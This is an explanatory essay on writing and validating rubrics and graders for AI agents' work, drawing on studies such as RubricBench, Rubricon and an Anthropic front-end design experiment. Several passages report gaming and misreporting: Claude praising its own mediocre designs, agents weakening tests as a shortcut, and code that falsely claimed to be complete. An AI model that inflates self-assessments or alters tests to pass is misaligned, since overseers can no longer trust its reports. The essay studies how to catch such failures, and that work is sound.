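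The company also wants the team to understand what a finished story requires before the sprint begins, and it warns against leaving that discussion until the end. So agile teams still write most of their criteria before doing the work, but they do it one small piece at a time and can use what they learned from the last piece. The owner of the checkout page could approve the layout before deciding how the discount code should behave. The agent would have to stop and show the owner each piece, because if it runs for hours and delivers everything at once, the owner has only one chance to learn from the results.

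### Turning verdicts into criteria

The owner can start by asking the agent for a dozen quick drafts and marking each one good or bad. Next to each bad draft, they write the reason in plain words, such as "I couldn't find the total" or "this looks like someone else's shop". One or two reasons will probably keep coming up.

The next step is to turn the reasons into criteria. "I couldn't find the total" might become a requirement that the total is visible on a phone without scrolling. The owner should also check this requirement against the drafts they liked. If one of those also requires scrolling to see the total, the complaint was about something else, perhaps the type size.

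Then the grader applies the criteria to the same drafts, and the owner compares its verdicts with their own. Suppose the owner rejected seven drafts and accepted five. If the grader fails six of the seven and one of the five, its coverage is 86% and its false failure rate is 20%. With so few drafts, these percentages are only a rough guide, since missing one more bad draft would lower coverage to 71%. Each disagreement is worth reading, because the grader may have misapplied a criterion, the criterion may be wrong, or the owner may have been hasty. The owner fixes the problem and repeats the process with new drafts.

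Researchers have begun to automate parts of this process. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model uses the current rubric to predict an expert reviewer's comments, and a second step revises the rubric where the predictions fail. The program records which criteria led to each prediction so it can tell which one to fix. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that revises draft rubrics according to how they score sample answers, but still recommends that human experts always review the result. With *iRULER* (2026), people write their own rubrics for revising a text and can get rubric-based feedback on both the text and the rubric.

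A person with no drafts to grade may still have a good example from elsewhere. Anthropic advises users who have no rubric to give Claude a piece of work they know to be good, ask what makes it good, and turn the analysis into criteria. It claims that this often works better than writing criteria with no example, though it gives no figures. But a single example also has features that don't matter, and the rubric may include them. If the owner admires a bookshop's checkout page, the rubric might require a picture of the cover next to each item. A second good example from a different kind of shop would help show which features the owner cares about.

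### Anthropic's front-end design experiment

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described an attempt to apply written criteria to visual taste. Left to itself, Claude tended to produce web pages that worked but looked bland, and when it graded its own designs it praised them even if they were plainly mediocre. The engineer therefore used one agent to build the pages and another to grade them, and gave both of them four criteria:

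- **Design quality** asks whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- **Originality** asks whether there are signs of deliberate choices, as opposed to templates and default components.
- **Craft** covers technical basics such as spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of headings.
- **Functionality** asks whether users can understand the page and complete their tasks without guessing.

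The engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The originality criterion also penalised purple gradients over white cards, a telltale sign of AI-generated pages. Both choices depended on seeing results. Someone who had never seen Claude's pages would have had no reason to mention purple gradients or give craft less weight.

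The engineer showed the grader sample evaluations with detailed scores (few-shot prompting) to bring its judgments closer to their own taste. This also made its scores shift less from one round to the next. The grader opened each page in a browser, clicked through it, took screenshots and wrote a critique. The builder then either refined the design or, if the scores weren't improving, abandoned it for a different style. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take up to four hours.

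In one run, the builder made a website for a fictional Dutch art museum. By the ninth round it was a polished page with a dark background, much as the engineer had expected. In the tenth, the builder discarded that design and made a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor and pictures on the walls, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways. The engineer hadn't seen Claude make that kind of leap in a single attempt. Probably nobody would have written a criterion for this design beforehand, although the "originality" criterion allowed it.

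The criteria affected the designs in ways the engineer hadn't fully expected. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages look more alike. The builder and the grader could both read the criteria, so a phrase meant to describe a standard also worked as a style instruction. Even the first-round pages, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made with no criteria. That fits the case for writing criteria first, since the builder had only the criteria to guide it at that point.

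Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off. The engineer thought the later versions were better on the whole, but regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last one. The grader may have missed something the engineer liked, or the designs may have become too elaborate, since they tended to grow more complex with each round. Anyone who uses a loop like this should save every version, because the best one may not be the last.

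This evidence comes from one engineer, who wrote the criteria, tuned the grader and judged the pages. The engineer didn't report how often a middle version won. There was also no controlled comparison with runs that had as many rounds but no criteria, and ten attempts at a museum page might well produce a surprising one anyway.

### Can moving criteria excuse anything?

The temptation to change criteria to fit a disappointing result is harder to resist when changing them is part of the method. The EvalGen participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that an occasional common noun didn't bother them. Or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing it. An observer couldn't tell which had happened, and the participants themselves might not have known.

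The usual reply is to freeze a version of the criteria and test it on fresh samples. The owner writes version one from the first dozen drafts, then applies it unchanged to drafts that weren't used to write it. If the results still match the owner's own judgment, the criteria apply beyond the quirks of the first batch. The owner can still change a criterion afterwards, but the change goes into version two with a written reason, and drafts that passed under version one need regrading.

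*Evalet* (2025) tested revised criteria in roughly this way. After participants had rewritten criteria to correct a grader's mistakes, the researchers generated another 100 outputs for each task and applied the new criteria to the ones known to cause the same mistakes. They graded each output three times because the model's verdicts varied even at its most consistent setting. By contrast, *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) told its 15 practitioners to stop once they felt satisfied with their criteria, but someone can be satisfied with criteria that fit only the outputs they have looked at.

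Fresh samples show whether the criteria match the owner's verdicts today, but they won't reveal that the owner's standard has slipped if the criteria have slipped with it. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) used a repeated item to look for this kind of change. In the study, 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, without being told that the same human-written idea was included both times.

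The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance. Individual ratings were much less steady, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity hardly changed, so people can keep the same priorities and still score the same work differently. Between the two ratings, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to choose ideas that matched the first ratings. Its choices seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared once they adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

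The shop owner can use this method by mixing a few old drafts into each new batch and grading them again without checking the earlier verdicts. If drafts that failed in the first batch now pass, and no written change to the criteria explains why, the owner's standard has probably slipped. A single old draft wouldn't be enough to tell. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating of the repeated idea had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently counted as a real change of mind.

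## The case for judging quality as a whole

Some people doubt that any list of criteria can capture quality, whether the owner writes it before the first draft or after many drafts. A checkout page can pass every scored check and still look as if several people built its parts separately. An experienced designer would notice this at a glance but might not be able to name a rule the page breaks. On this view, the owner should rely on *holistic judgment*, which means judging the work as a whole rather than adding up scores on separate criteria.

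The case for holistic judgment is strongest where good answers can look very different from one another, as with essays, designs and most writing, whereas checking whether an order reached the database doesn't require an expert's judgment.

### Sadler on preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes the argument about university marking. Since the mid-1990s, universities had increasingly given students a fixed list of criteria, scored each criterion separately and combined the scores into a grade. When Sadler talked to academics in a wide range of subjects, he found that many of them formed an impression of the whole essay as they read and only afterwards filled in the separate scores. If the total disagreed with their impression, they often adjusted the scores to make the two match, and they were reluctant to tell students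 or colleagues about it.

In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many made no use of the written criteria, and the others used them mostly to refine, check or justify a grade they had already reached. A completed rubric can therefore look like the basis for a grade even though the marker filled it in afterwards to fit that grade.

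Sadler thinks the lists are partly to blame. A typical list for essays has 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have gone on. Sometimes the criterion that matters most is missing from the list, and the marker notices this only on reading a particular essay. The marker can't openly use it, because a fixed list amounts to a promise that nothing else will count. The shop owner has made no such promise and can add the criterion to the next version.

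He also proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is complete. The list has missed something if there is a clearly outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The second kind is easy to find in software, where people sometimes reject code that passes all its tests.

A longer list wouldn't necessarily help, because criteria affect one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, and any of these could change how good the work is. On the checkout page, jokey button labels might be fine and so might a sober, bank-like layout, but together they could make buyers wonder whether the shop is real. A grader who scores wording and layout separately has nowhere to record this. Adding up scores also doesn't allow for work so good in one respect that an expert would overlook its faults elsewhere.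 Compulsory checks stop a strength from outweighing a fatal fault, but they don't help when a strength should outweigh other faults.

Even a marker who perfectly follows the list of criteria and the rule for combining scores cannot always reach the right grade, a problem Sadler calls *indeterminacy*. Clearer wording can fix an ambiguous criterion but not this problem.

Sadler acknowledges that his argument has limits. He excludes technical work where agreed, measurable criteria fully define quality, such as a problem-solving method that only has to work, run efficiently and handle hard cases. He also concedes that there is no independent way to establish an essay's "true" grade. He prefers holistic judgment because it can take more into account, which could make it more accurate but doesn't show that it is.

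Judging work as a whole has also had problems in marking. Markers get tired, let a student's personality influence the grade, and gradually become more lenient or severe. After several excellent essays, a middling one looks worse than it is. Sadler expects scores on separate criteria to have at least some of the same problems, since people make those judgments too.

### Knowing without being able to say

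Some criteria may be missing from the list because nobody can put them into words. Sadler draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who called what people know but cannot explain *tacit knowledge*. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may be unable to explain how, or may explain it wrongly.

Recognising things works in much the same way. Medical students can learn a disease's symptoms from a textbook, but they still need practice at the bedside to recognise it in a patient. Polanyi also describes how the British police used a file of 550 facial features to build a suspect's likeness, but the likeness served only as one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about. Likewise, the owner of a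 checkout page may see nothing wrong in a screenshot but dislike the page as soon as they try to buy something.

Polanyi argues that people rely on the parts of a thing while they attend to the whole. If they focus on the parts, they lose sight of the whole, like a batsman who misses the stroke because he looks at the bat instead of the ball. A grader who checks a page button by button could lose track of how it fits together for the same reason. But Polanyi also thinks that taking something apart deepens a person's understanding of it if they then put it back together. So a grader can still use a checklist, but has reason to look at the whole page again afterwards.

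Tacit knowledge explains how an expert could be right without being able to say why, but it doesn't show that a particular expert is right. Someone with bad taste can be just as confident. A criterion that nobody can state today may also be stated later. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the actions that make up a skill, though he thinks such studies are always incomplete.

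He adds that definitions of things in the world eventually depend on pointing to examples. An owner who can't define "looks right" can still point to pages that look right, or choose between two drafts.

### Comparing instead of scoring

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to turn such choices into measurements. His *law of comparative judgment* gives each object a position on a scale of perceived quality. A judge's impression of an object varies around that position from one occasion to the next. The farther apart two objects are, the more often the better one wins a comparison, so its share of wins gives an estimate of the distance between them.

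Judges comparing two objects don't have to agree on what mark each deserves. A harsh judge thinks less of both, so the harshness cancels out in the comparison.

Thurstone used the normal distribution, but a later version has simpler mathematics. If A has quality a and B has quality b, the logarithm of the odds that A wins equals the difference between them:

log[P / (1 − P)] = a − b

Solving for P gives

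P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

This is called the *Bradley–Terry model*. Two works with equal scores each win half the time. A score difference of 1 gives the better work a 73% chance of winning, since e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit the recorded wins. Judges don't need to compare every pair, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model can estimate how A would do against C.

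Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, proposed this kind of comparison as a replacement for marking. He argued that adding up many small judgments tends to make marks more consistent at the expense of measuring what matters. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on 564 geography essays about flood defences, asking 23 teachers and examiners to read two essays at a time and choose the better one. The judges had a short statement of what matters in geography but no mark scheme. After the first few rounds, a program made the comparative judgment *adaptive* by choosing pairs that seemed close in quality, since comparing a superb essay with a dreadful one yields little information.

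The judges made 3,519 comparisons, 2.2% of all the possible pairs. The resulting order had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Its correlation with the essays' marks in the real exam was only 0.63. But different examiners' marks on a similar question had a correlation of only 0.59, so the mismatch may be due as much to the marks as to the comparisons.

Several judges gave the strength of an essay's argument as a reason for their choice, although the words "argue" and "argument" appear nowhere in the mark scheme. Sadler would presumably say that the mark scheme had missed an important criterion. An exam board might reply that the judges were rewarding something the students didn't know would count.

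Researchers have challenged the 0.97 figure. Reliability here depends on the spread of the scores relative to the typical error in a score (4.96 against 0.81 in this study). Anything that stretches the scale will raise the reliability even if the order is no more accurate, and adaptive pairing can do that. If two essays are equally good but one wins its early comparisons by luck, the program tends to give them different opponents, and the later comparisons may never show that the essays are equally good.

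*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes a study by Bramley and Vitello that compared adaptive pairs with random ones. Separate groups of examiners used the two methods on the same 150 English exam scripts. The adaptive method again gave a reliability of 0.97, but this fell to 0.84 after a correction for the stretched scale. Random pairs gave 0.72, but their scores agreed slightly better with other measures of the students' ability, so the adaptive method was not clearly more accurate despite its higher reliability.

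Comparison also takes time. The median judgment in the geography study took 133 seconds. At that pace, 3,519 comparisons would take about 130 hours, or nearly 14 minutes for each essay of two pages or less. *Comparative Judgement*, from the exam board AQA, concludes that the method is too costly for now to replace exam marking. Time is less of an obstacle for someone comparing three drafts of a checkout page.

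### Blind comparisons of AI work

*GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) compares AI work with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and a finished deliverable for each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's deliverable with a model's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or the two were equally good.

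Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, published in September 2025, winning or tying just under half of its comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2. These figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model can score 50% while losing more comparisons than it wins. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, for example, a model at 50% would have won 40% and lost 50%.

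Comparing a model's work with a professional's gives a result that is easier to interpret than a ranking of models. But the overall verdict can hide very different strengths. OpenAI found that Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Someone who needs a correct tax calculation would want to know whether a model won for its accuracy or its appearance. The experts also agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, so a single expert's choice is weak evidence about any one deliverable.

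### Whether a checklist improves the overall verdict

A grader could also read a checklist before giving an overall verdict. If experts miss things, the checklist should help, but experiments with model graders have had mixed results. Qian and colleagues found that a model-written rubric could help or hurt, depending on how the model had written it. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* tested six ways of generating checklists. Using checklists only on some questions tended to help when the grader compared two answers, but helped less consistently when it scored one answer at a time.

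Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, cite that study and four others to support the point that adding a checklist as guidance doesn't necessarily improve a holistic verdict. They also cite RubricBench, which found that model-written rubrics did substantially worse than human ones. Their own experiment replaced the overall verdict with separate answers to each item on a task-specific checklist. A model read the log of an agent's work and answered yes, no or "not enough evidence" for each item. The score was the share of decided items that got a yes. For comparison, the same model also used the log to give the whole run one score from 0 to 10.

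Qin and colleagues first measured how well each score separated runs that had passed the task's official tests from runs that had failed. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing would give 0.5. The checklist reached 0.689 and the overall score 0.619. On runs that both methods had scored, they estimated a difference of 0.056, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118, so the true difference could be zero. The comparison also favored the checklist, because the model that wrote it had seen the official tests.

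The comparison with human judges is fairer. Five people assessed 96 runs before they saw any checklist. The checklist score matched their preferences between runs 73% of the time, and the overall score matched them 61% of the time. A generic checklist, with the same five questions for every task, matched them only 57% of the time, so the checklist did better than the overall score only when its questions suited the task.

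This is evidence against asking a model for one overall score, but weaker evidence against trusting an expert's overall judgment. Sadler has in mind someone with years of practice looking at a finished essay, while Qin and colleagues tested a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, on records of an agent's actions. The human judges in the same study showed a different weakness in overall impressions. Using only the logs, they gave successful runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 for progress and failed runs 7.88. The logs didn't always show the state of the final file, so a failed run could look nearly complete. A careful reader would have needed to open the file or run the tests to tell the difference.

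### Whether the winner is good enough

If the owner compares three drafts, one will rank first even if all three are terrible. The Bradley–Terry model, which estimates scores from such comparisons, has the same limitation. Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted wins unchanged, and no score marks the point at which work becomes acceptable.

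One solution is to include a page whose quality the owner has already judged. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest something similar for late essays, which judges could compare with essays whose place in the order is already well established. For accepting work, the reference should be the least impressive page the owner would still publish, because many acceptable pages would lose to a page the owner loves. Unlike the pixel comparison with the mock-up, this test doesn't require the new page to resemble the reference, so an unusual design can win.

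Suppose ten people at the shop each choose between the new page and the reference, and the owner accepts the new page if at least four prefer it. If their choices are independent, a page exactly as good as the reference will get fewer than four votes about 17% of the time, which is a false reject. A page one unit worse on the Bradley–Terry scale has a 27% chance of winning each vote. It will get at least four votes, a false accept, also about 27% of the time. More voters would reduce both errors. A shop with one owner and no staff can't add voters, and asking the same person ten times wouldn't give ten independent answers.

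An agent also needs to know what to change, and "the other one is better" doesn't help it much. The owner can choose first and then give a reason the agent can act on, such as "the total gets lost beside the discount box." Sadler proposes this order for students who judge one another's work. The reason needs testing, because people may come up with an explanation that had little to do with their choice, as the lecturers who turned to the criteria only after settling on a grade may have done. The owner can ask the agent to fix only the total and then compare the new version with the old one. If the owner doesn't prefer the new version, the position of the total probably wasn't what bothered them.

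## Can people or models write the right list of criteria?

People who prefer holistic judgment doubt that any list of criteria can cover everything that matters, whether it was written before the drafts or drawn from them. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by having the same grader use lists from different authors and checking which list leads to choices that best match people's.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about everyday matters, programming, science and safety. People had already marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers kept only pairs that were hard to judge. In some, the worse answer was much longer, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone, and in others its reasoning contained a hidden mistake.

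Two annotators then separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer kept the ones they agreed on. Most requests ended up with four to six criteria. Each grader model chose between the answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
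|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some graders did worse than chance without a rubric because the worse answer often looked better. Rubrics the graders wrote themselves helped, but human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, with most models gaining about 27. The grader and the procedure stayed the same, so the difference came from the rubrics.

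Extra computation did not close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics for a request instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash remained at about 58% after repeated revision, but it reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight.

This is good evidence for writing criteria first, because the annotators wrote useful ones before seeing any results. It is weaker evidence that a list can cover everything. The reviewer removed subjective criteria and those the annotators disagreed about, and the researchers concede that yes-or-no checks may miss nuance in creative writing. They also deliberately chose difficult pairs, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests. The annotators had guidelines and a reviewer, which a small shop owner does not have.

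### Requirements that nobody states

Many of the criteria that models miss are implicit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even though the request mentions neither. A rubric covering only the stated requirements could pass a tour with a three-hour climb. Likewise, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon.

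The researchers compared the criteria from five automatic methods with the human ones. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. CheckEval, in which people choose the broad qualities before a model writes the questions, recovered the most. Of the automatic criteria, 54% to 76% matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call these "hallucinations", but that term is a little harsh because it would include any sensible criterion that the annotators had left out.

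Some of the unmatched criteria led to wrong grades, though. One user asked for Java code that would convert any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, so the human rubric required the answer to say so and state which queries the code would cover. The model's rubric treated "all the cases" as achievable and required a software library the user had never mentioned. With that rubric, the grader rejected an honest partial solution and accepted code that falsely claimed to be complete.

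### Faults in single criteria

A list can also cover the right subjects but contain criteria that don't work. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults that experts found in 85 rubrics into nine kinds. *Rubricon*, a paper on improving model-written rubrics, adds another kind, criteria that an empty answer would pass. Most of the examples below are adapted from these two papers.

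| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective wording | The email is professional | The email opens with a greeting |
| No stated ground truth | The answer names the male lead of the 2021 film *Dune* | The answer names Timothée Chalamet as the male lead of the 2021 film *Dune* |
| Two requirements in one | The answer includes the Greek alphabet and says how many letters it has | One criterion for the alphabet and another for the number 24 |
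| Needless rigidity | The program reads the file with the pandas library | The program reads the file correctly, including commas inside quotation marks |
| Passed by an empty answer | The report does not fabricate data | The report calculates its result from the figures in the request |

Replacing a subjective word with more objective criteria usually loses some of its meaning. An email can open with a greeting and still be rude, so "professional" needs several criteria, and even those won't cover everything the word means. Aich and colleagues accept a subjective word if the rubric gives examples of what counts, and keeping the word with examples is often the better choice.

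Missing ground truth is easy to overlook because the criterion itself can be clear. For example, "The totals are correct" is a clear criterion for 30 invoices, but a grader without the correct totals has to work out all 30 again, so whoever writes the criterion should attach them.

Splitting criteria has exceptions. *Rubricon* would keep a latitude and a longitude in one criterion, since neither is much use without the other. A criterion that requires a particular library is needlessly rigid only if the user didn't ask for that library.

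When a list rewards an empty answer, the cause is usually a criterion that begins with "does not." On the checkout list, a blank page passes the check that text does not spill out of its box, but this does no harm because the page fails the pay button check. Some prohibitions also have to stay, such as a rule that medical advice must not tell people to take prescription drugs unsupervised. A simple precaution is to run the whole list on an empty answer. Qin and colleagues tested their checklists on four records in which the agent had done no real work, and all four scored 0.

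Aich and colleagues also describe several faults in the list as a whole. It may leave out a requirement, count the same one twice, or reward padding, as when a recommendation earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons of any quality. It can also give minor requirements more weight than important ones. In one example, a memo has to recommend whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, a statistic and the headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation could still earn 15 points out of 16.

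### Looking for faults before using the list

Aich and colleagues also tested whether a program could identify these faults before anyone used the rubric. They took 60 rubrics that experts had written for agent tasks and damaged them in known ways, for example by deleting or merging criteria, to make 720 faulty versions. They then calculated 17 measures for each version. One builds on a formula that C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, in which a panel votes on whether each criterion is essential:

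CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

CVR stands for content validity ratio, N is the size of the panel, and n is the number who vote "essential". With a panel of five, a criterion scores 1 with five votes, 0.6 with four, and −0.2 with two. The average fell furthest when the researchers replaced real requirements with things that are easy to inflate, such as keywords or length.

A simple statistical classifier identified the right fault 75.0% of the time from the changes in the 17 measures. Claude Opus 4.8 read the rubrics directly and identified the right fault 56.7% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier, which used the differences between each damaged rubric and the original. Claude saw only one version, and a shop owner with a faulty list would also have no sound original to compare it with.

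Claude recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and missed the fault in all 60 rubrics that had lost their ground truth. Some of the undamaged rubrics may have had real faults, so a few of its complaints may have been fair. Still, an owner who asks a model to review a list should expect it to object to good criteria and miss some bad ones.

The researchers also report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five experts, decided which criteria were essential, so the result shows that a model and human experts disagreed about priorities. There is no particular reason to side with the model, since models did much worse than people at choosing criteria in RubricBench.

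### Using sample answers to improve a list

The *Rubricon* team looks for faults by trying the criteria on sample answers. A strong model and a weak one both answer the request, and a third model grades the answers against five draft rubrics. Each criterion then gets an *edge*:

edge = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass

A criterion that everyone passes has an edge of zero, and a negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The program keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge and looks for gaps in it. In the step that helped most, a model writes the worst answer it can that still meets every criterion. A second model, which hasn't seen the rubric, reviews that answer, and the problems it finds become new criteria. Finally, the program removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer would pass.

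To measure the effect, the team ranked answers from eight models with the automatic rubrics and with rubrics written by experts. Over four sets of tasks, the average correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order every time) rose from 0.364 for the first draft to 0.428 after two rounds of changes. Pooling all five drafts gave 0.402, but with an average of 103 criteria instead of 32.

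Trying criteria on real answers improves a list, but the result still falls far short of what experts write. On RubricBench, the improved rubrics identified the better answer 59.8% of the time, even after the team excluded about half of the comparisons because the scores were too close.

In one of the team's examples, a reasonable-looking addition can be seen to make a list worse. A user wrote that a friend who had eaten peanuts had severe throat swelling and was struggling to breathe, and asked about over-the-counter medicine. A new criterion required the answer not to be certain that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. An answer that said it was anaphylaxis lost the point, while one that said it "could be" kept it. The vaguer answer scored higher on the rubric with the additions but lower on a rubric written by physicians. The program later removed this criterion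 along with several others, which restored the physicians' order.

### Criteria from experts

The physicians' rubric in that example came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote and weighted by importance. None of their criteria for the peanut question concerned how certain the answer sounded. They presumably knew that in an emergency a cautious diagnosis matters much less than getting the friend to a hospital. A general rule against overconfidence would have been wrong here.

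Knowledge like this is expensive to collect. *Rubricon* notes that a set of expert rubrics can take hundreds of physicians or bankers to produce, which is why so many people want to automate the work. On 1,704 of the HealthBench conversations, rankings from *Rubricon*'s own rubrics correlated with those from the physicians' rubrics at an average of only 0.388.

Expert rubrics have problems too, since knowing a subject well doesn't mean someone can write criteria that other people can apply. The team found that the human-written sample answers in HealthBench did not score highly on the physicians' own criteria. The people who wrote the answers may have been less thorough than those who wrote the criteria, or the criteria may require more than a good answer needs. The team also left out the chemistry section of ProfBench, another expert collection, because some of its criteria were vague and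 it was inconsistent about how precise a number had to be.

### Criteria from the actual setting

A list can also improve if its author first studies the place where the work will go. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* on 500 software problems, mostly bug fixes. An agent explored the project's files, then wrote criteria about where the change should be, whether it met the request, whether it avoided shortcuts such as weakening the tests, and whether it would run properly. A second model graded 16 attempted solutions to each problem against the list, without running any code, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one.

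They did this with attempts from two models. For Qwen3-Coder, picking an attempt at random would have solved 39.6% of the problems. Picking with a grader that judged each solution without a rubric solved 50.2%, and picking with the rubric solved 54.2%. A perfect grader would have reached 65.6%, since none of the attempts worked on the remaining problems. For the weaker Qwen3-32B, the results were 22.6% at random, 37.1% with the grader without a rubric, and 40.6% with the rubric.

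In a blog post about *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), the researchers report that when the same model had to write its criteria from the problem description alone, without access to the project, the result fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and by 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. That would leave them at about 36.6% and 52.8%. For Qwen3-32B, such a rubric was no better than having none, while for Qwen3-Coder it kept most of its advantage. The researchers conclude that studying the project is "not optional", which fits the Qwen3-32B result better.

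Even an author who has studied the project writes some bad criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the criteria failed by solutions that passed the project's tests but scored poorly on the rubric. GPT-5 labeled 54% of these failures as useful, often because the solution had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% included failures on criteria that repeated others or required one particular fix. Human developers' solutions also tended to lose points on criteria about where the change should be.

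An agent redesigning the checkout page could study the shop's other pages in the same way. It might find that every price elsewhere includes tax and make that a criterion, though the owner would never have thought to mention it. But the existing pages show only what the shop does now. If the owner wants a new design because the old one looks dated, criteria drawn from the old pages would preserve that look.

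### Recording where each criterion came from

A list with many sources is easier to check if each criterion has a record of its origin, or *provenance*. Qin and colleagues required this when a model wrote their checklists. Every item had to include a way to verify it and an exact quotation from the task's instructions, and a script rejected any item whose quotation did not appear in the instructions. Of the 713 items for 87 tasks, existing tests covered 82.3%, a program could decide another 14.9% if somebody wrote the check, and 2.8% needed a grader's judgment. The last figure is low because the tasks came with official tests. A list for a request to make something "look right" would need far more judgment.

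The quotation makes it harder for a model to add a requirement like the unrequested software library. It doesn't prove that the criterion follows from the quoted words or reveal what the instructions left out. On 20 new tasks, the categories the researchers used to audit their checklists covered 355 of 357 requirements, but the instructions stated all of these. An author could quote "for the elderly" to support a rest break on the walking tour, but only after thinking of rest breaks.

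The owner of the checkout page could use broader labels, such as "my request", "the mock-up", "accessibility standard" and "the agent's guess". The guesses are the ones to read before work starts. There will usually be only a few, and deleting a wrong one takes seconds.

### Asking the person who made the request

Some missing details can't be found in the instructions or files, or supplied by an expert, because only the requester knows them. One user in *RubricBench* typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". If this is a single deposit, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 689,000 at 6%. The human rubric therefore required the answer to point out the missing rate, ask for it, and not calculate from guesses. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the grader rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

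This is a problem for anyone who lets an agent write its own criteria. If the agent lists a guess as a fact, it has no reason to ask about it, and the work can pass every check while answering a question the user didn't ask. Writing the questions before the criteria would help, because it's then easy to spot a criterion that depends on an unanswered question.

Some agents rarely ask questions, even though asking greatly raised the success rate in Li and colleagues' freelance programming jobs. But the agent that asked still did worse than when it had the full requirements from the start. The simulated client could have answered any question, so at least part of the gap probably came from questions the agent never thought to ask. An agent has to suspect that rest breaks matter before it can ask about them, and it needs the same ability to write a criterion about them.

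A real client also can't answer every question. The shop owner can say whether most buyers use phones, but probably can't say how much white space they want. For questions of taste, the agent could show the owner two quick versions of the page before starting the full job and ask which is closer to what they want.

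## Do graders apply the criteria correctly?

Even a good list of criteria can give wrong results, because the grader may misread a clear criterion or look for the evidence in the wrong place. Researchers measure how often graders err by having them apply criteria to work that people have already graded, then counting the differences.

### Two bankers and 2,464 criteria

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, ran such a test on 24 tasks from BankerToolBench, a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work, such as building a spreadsheet that values a company. Each task takes a banker five hours on average. An agent attempted each task once and submitted Excel, PowerPoint, Word or PDF files. Experts had already written between 67 and 128 yes-or-no criteria for each task, 2,464 in total.

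Two practising bankers opened the files and separately marked each criterion as met or unmet. They agreed on 92.1% of them. Some of this agreement could be luck, because two people who marked "met" most of the time without looking would often give the same answer. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

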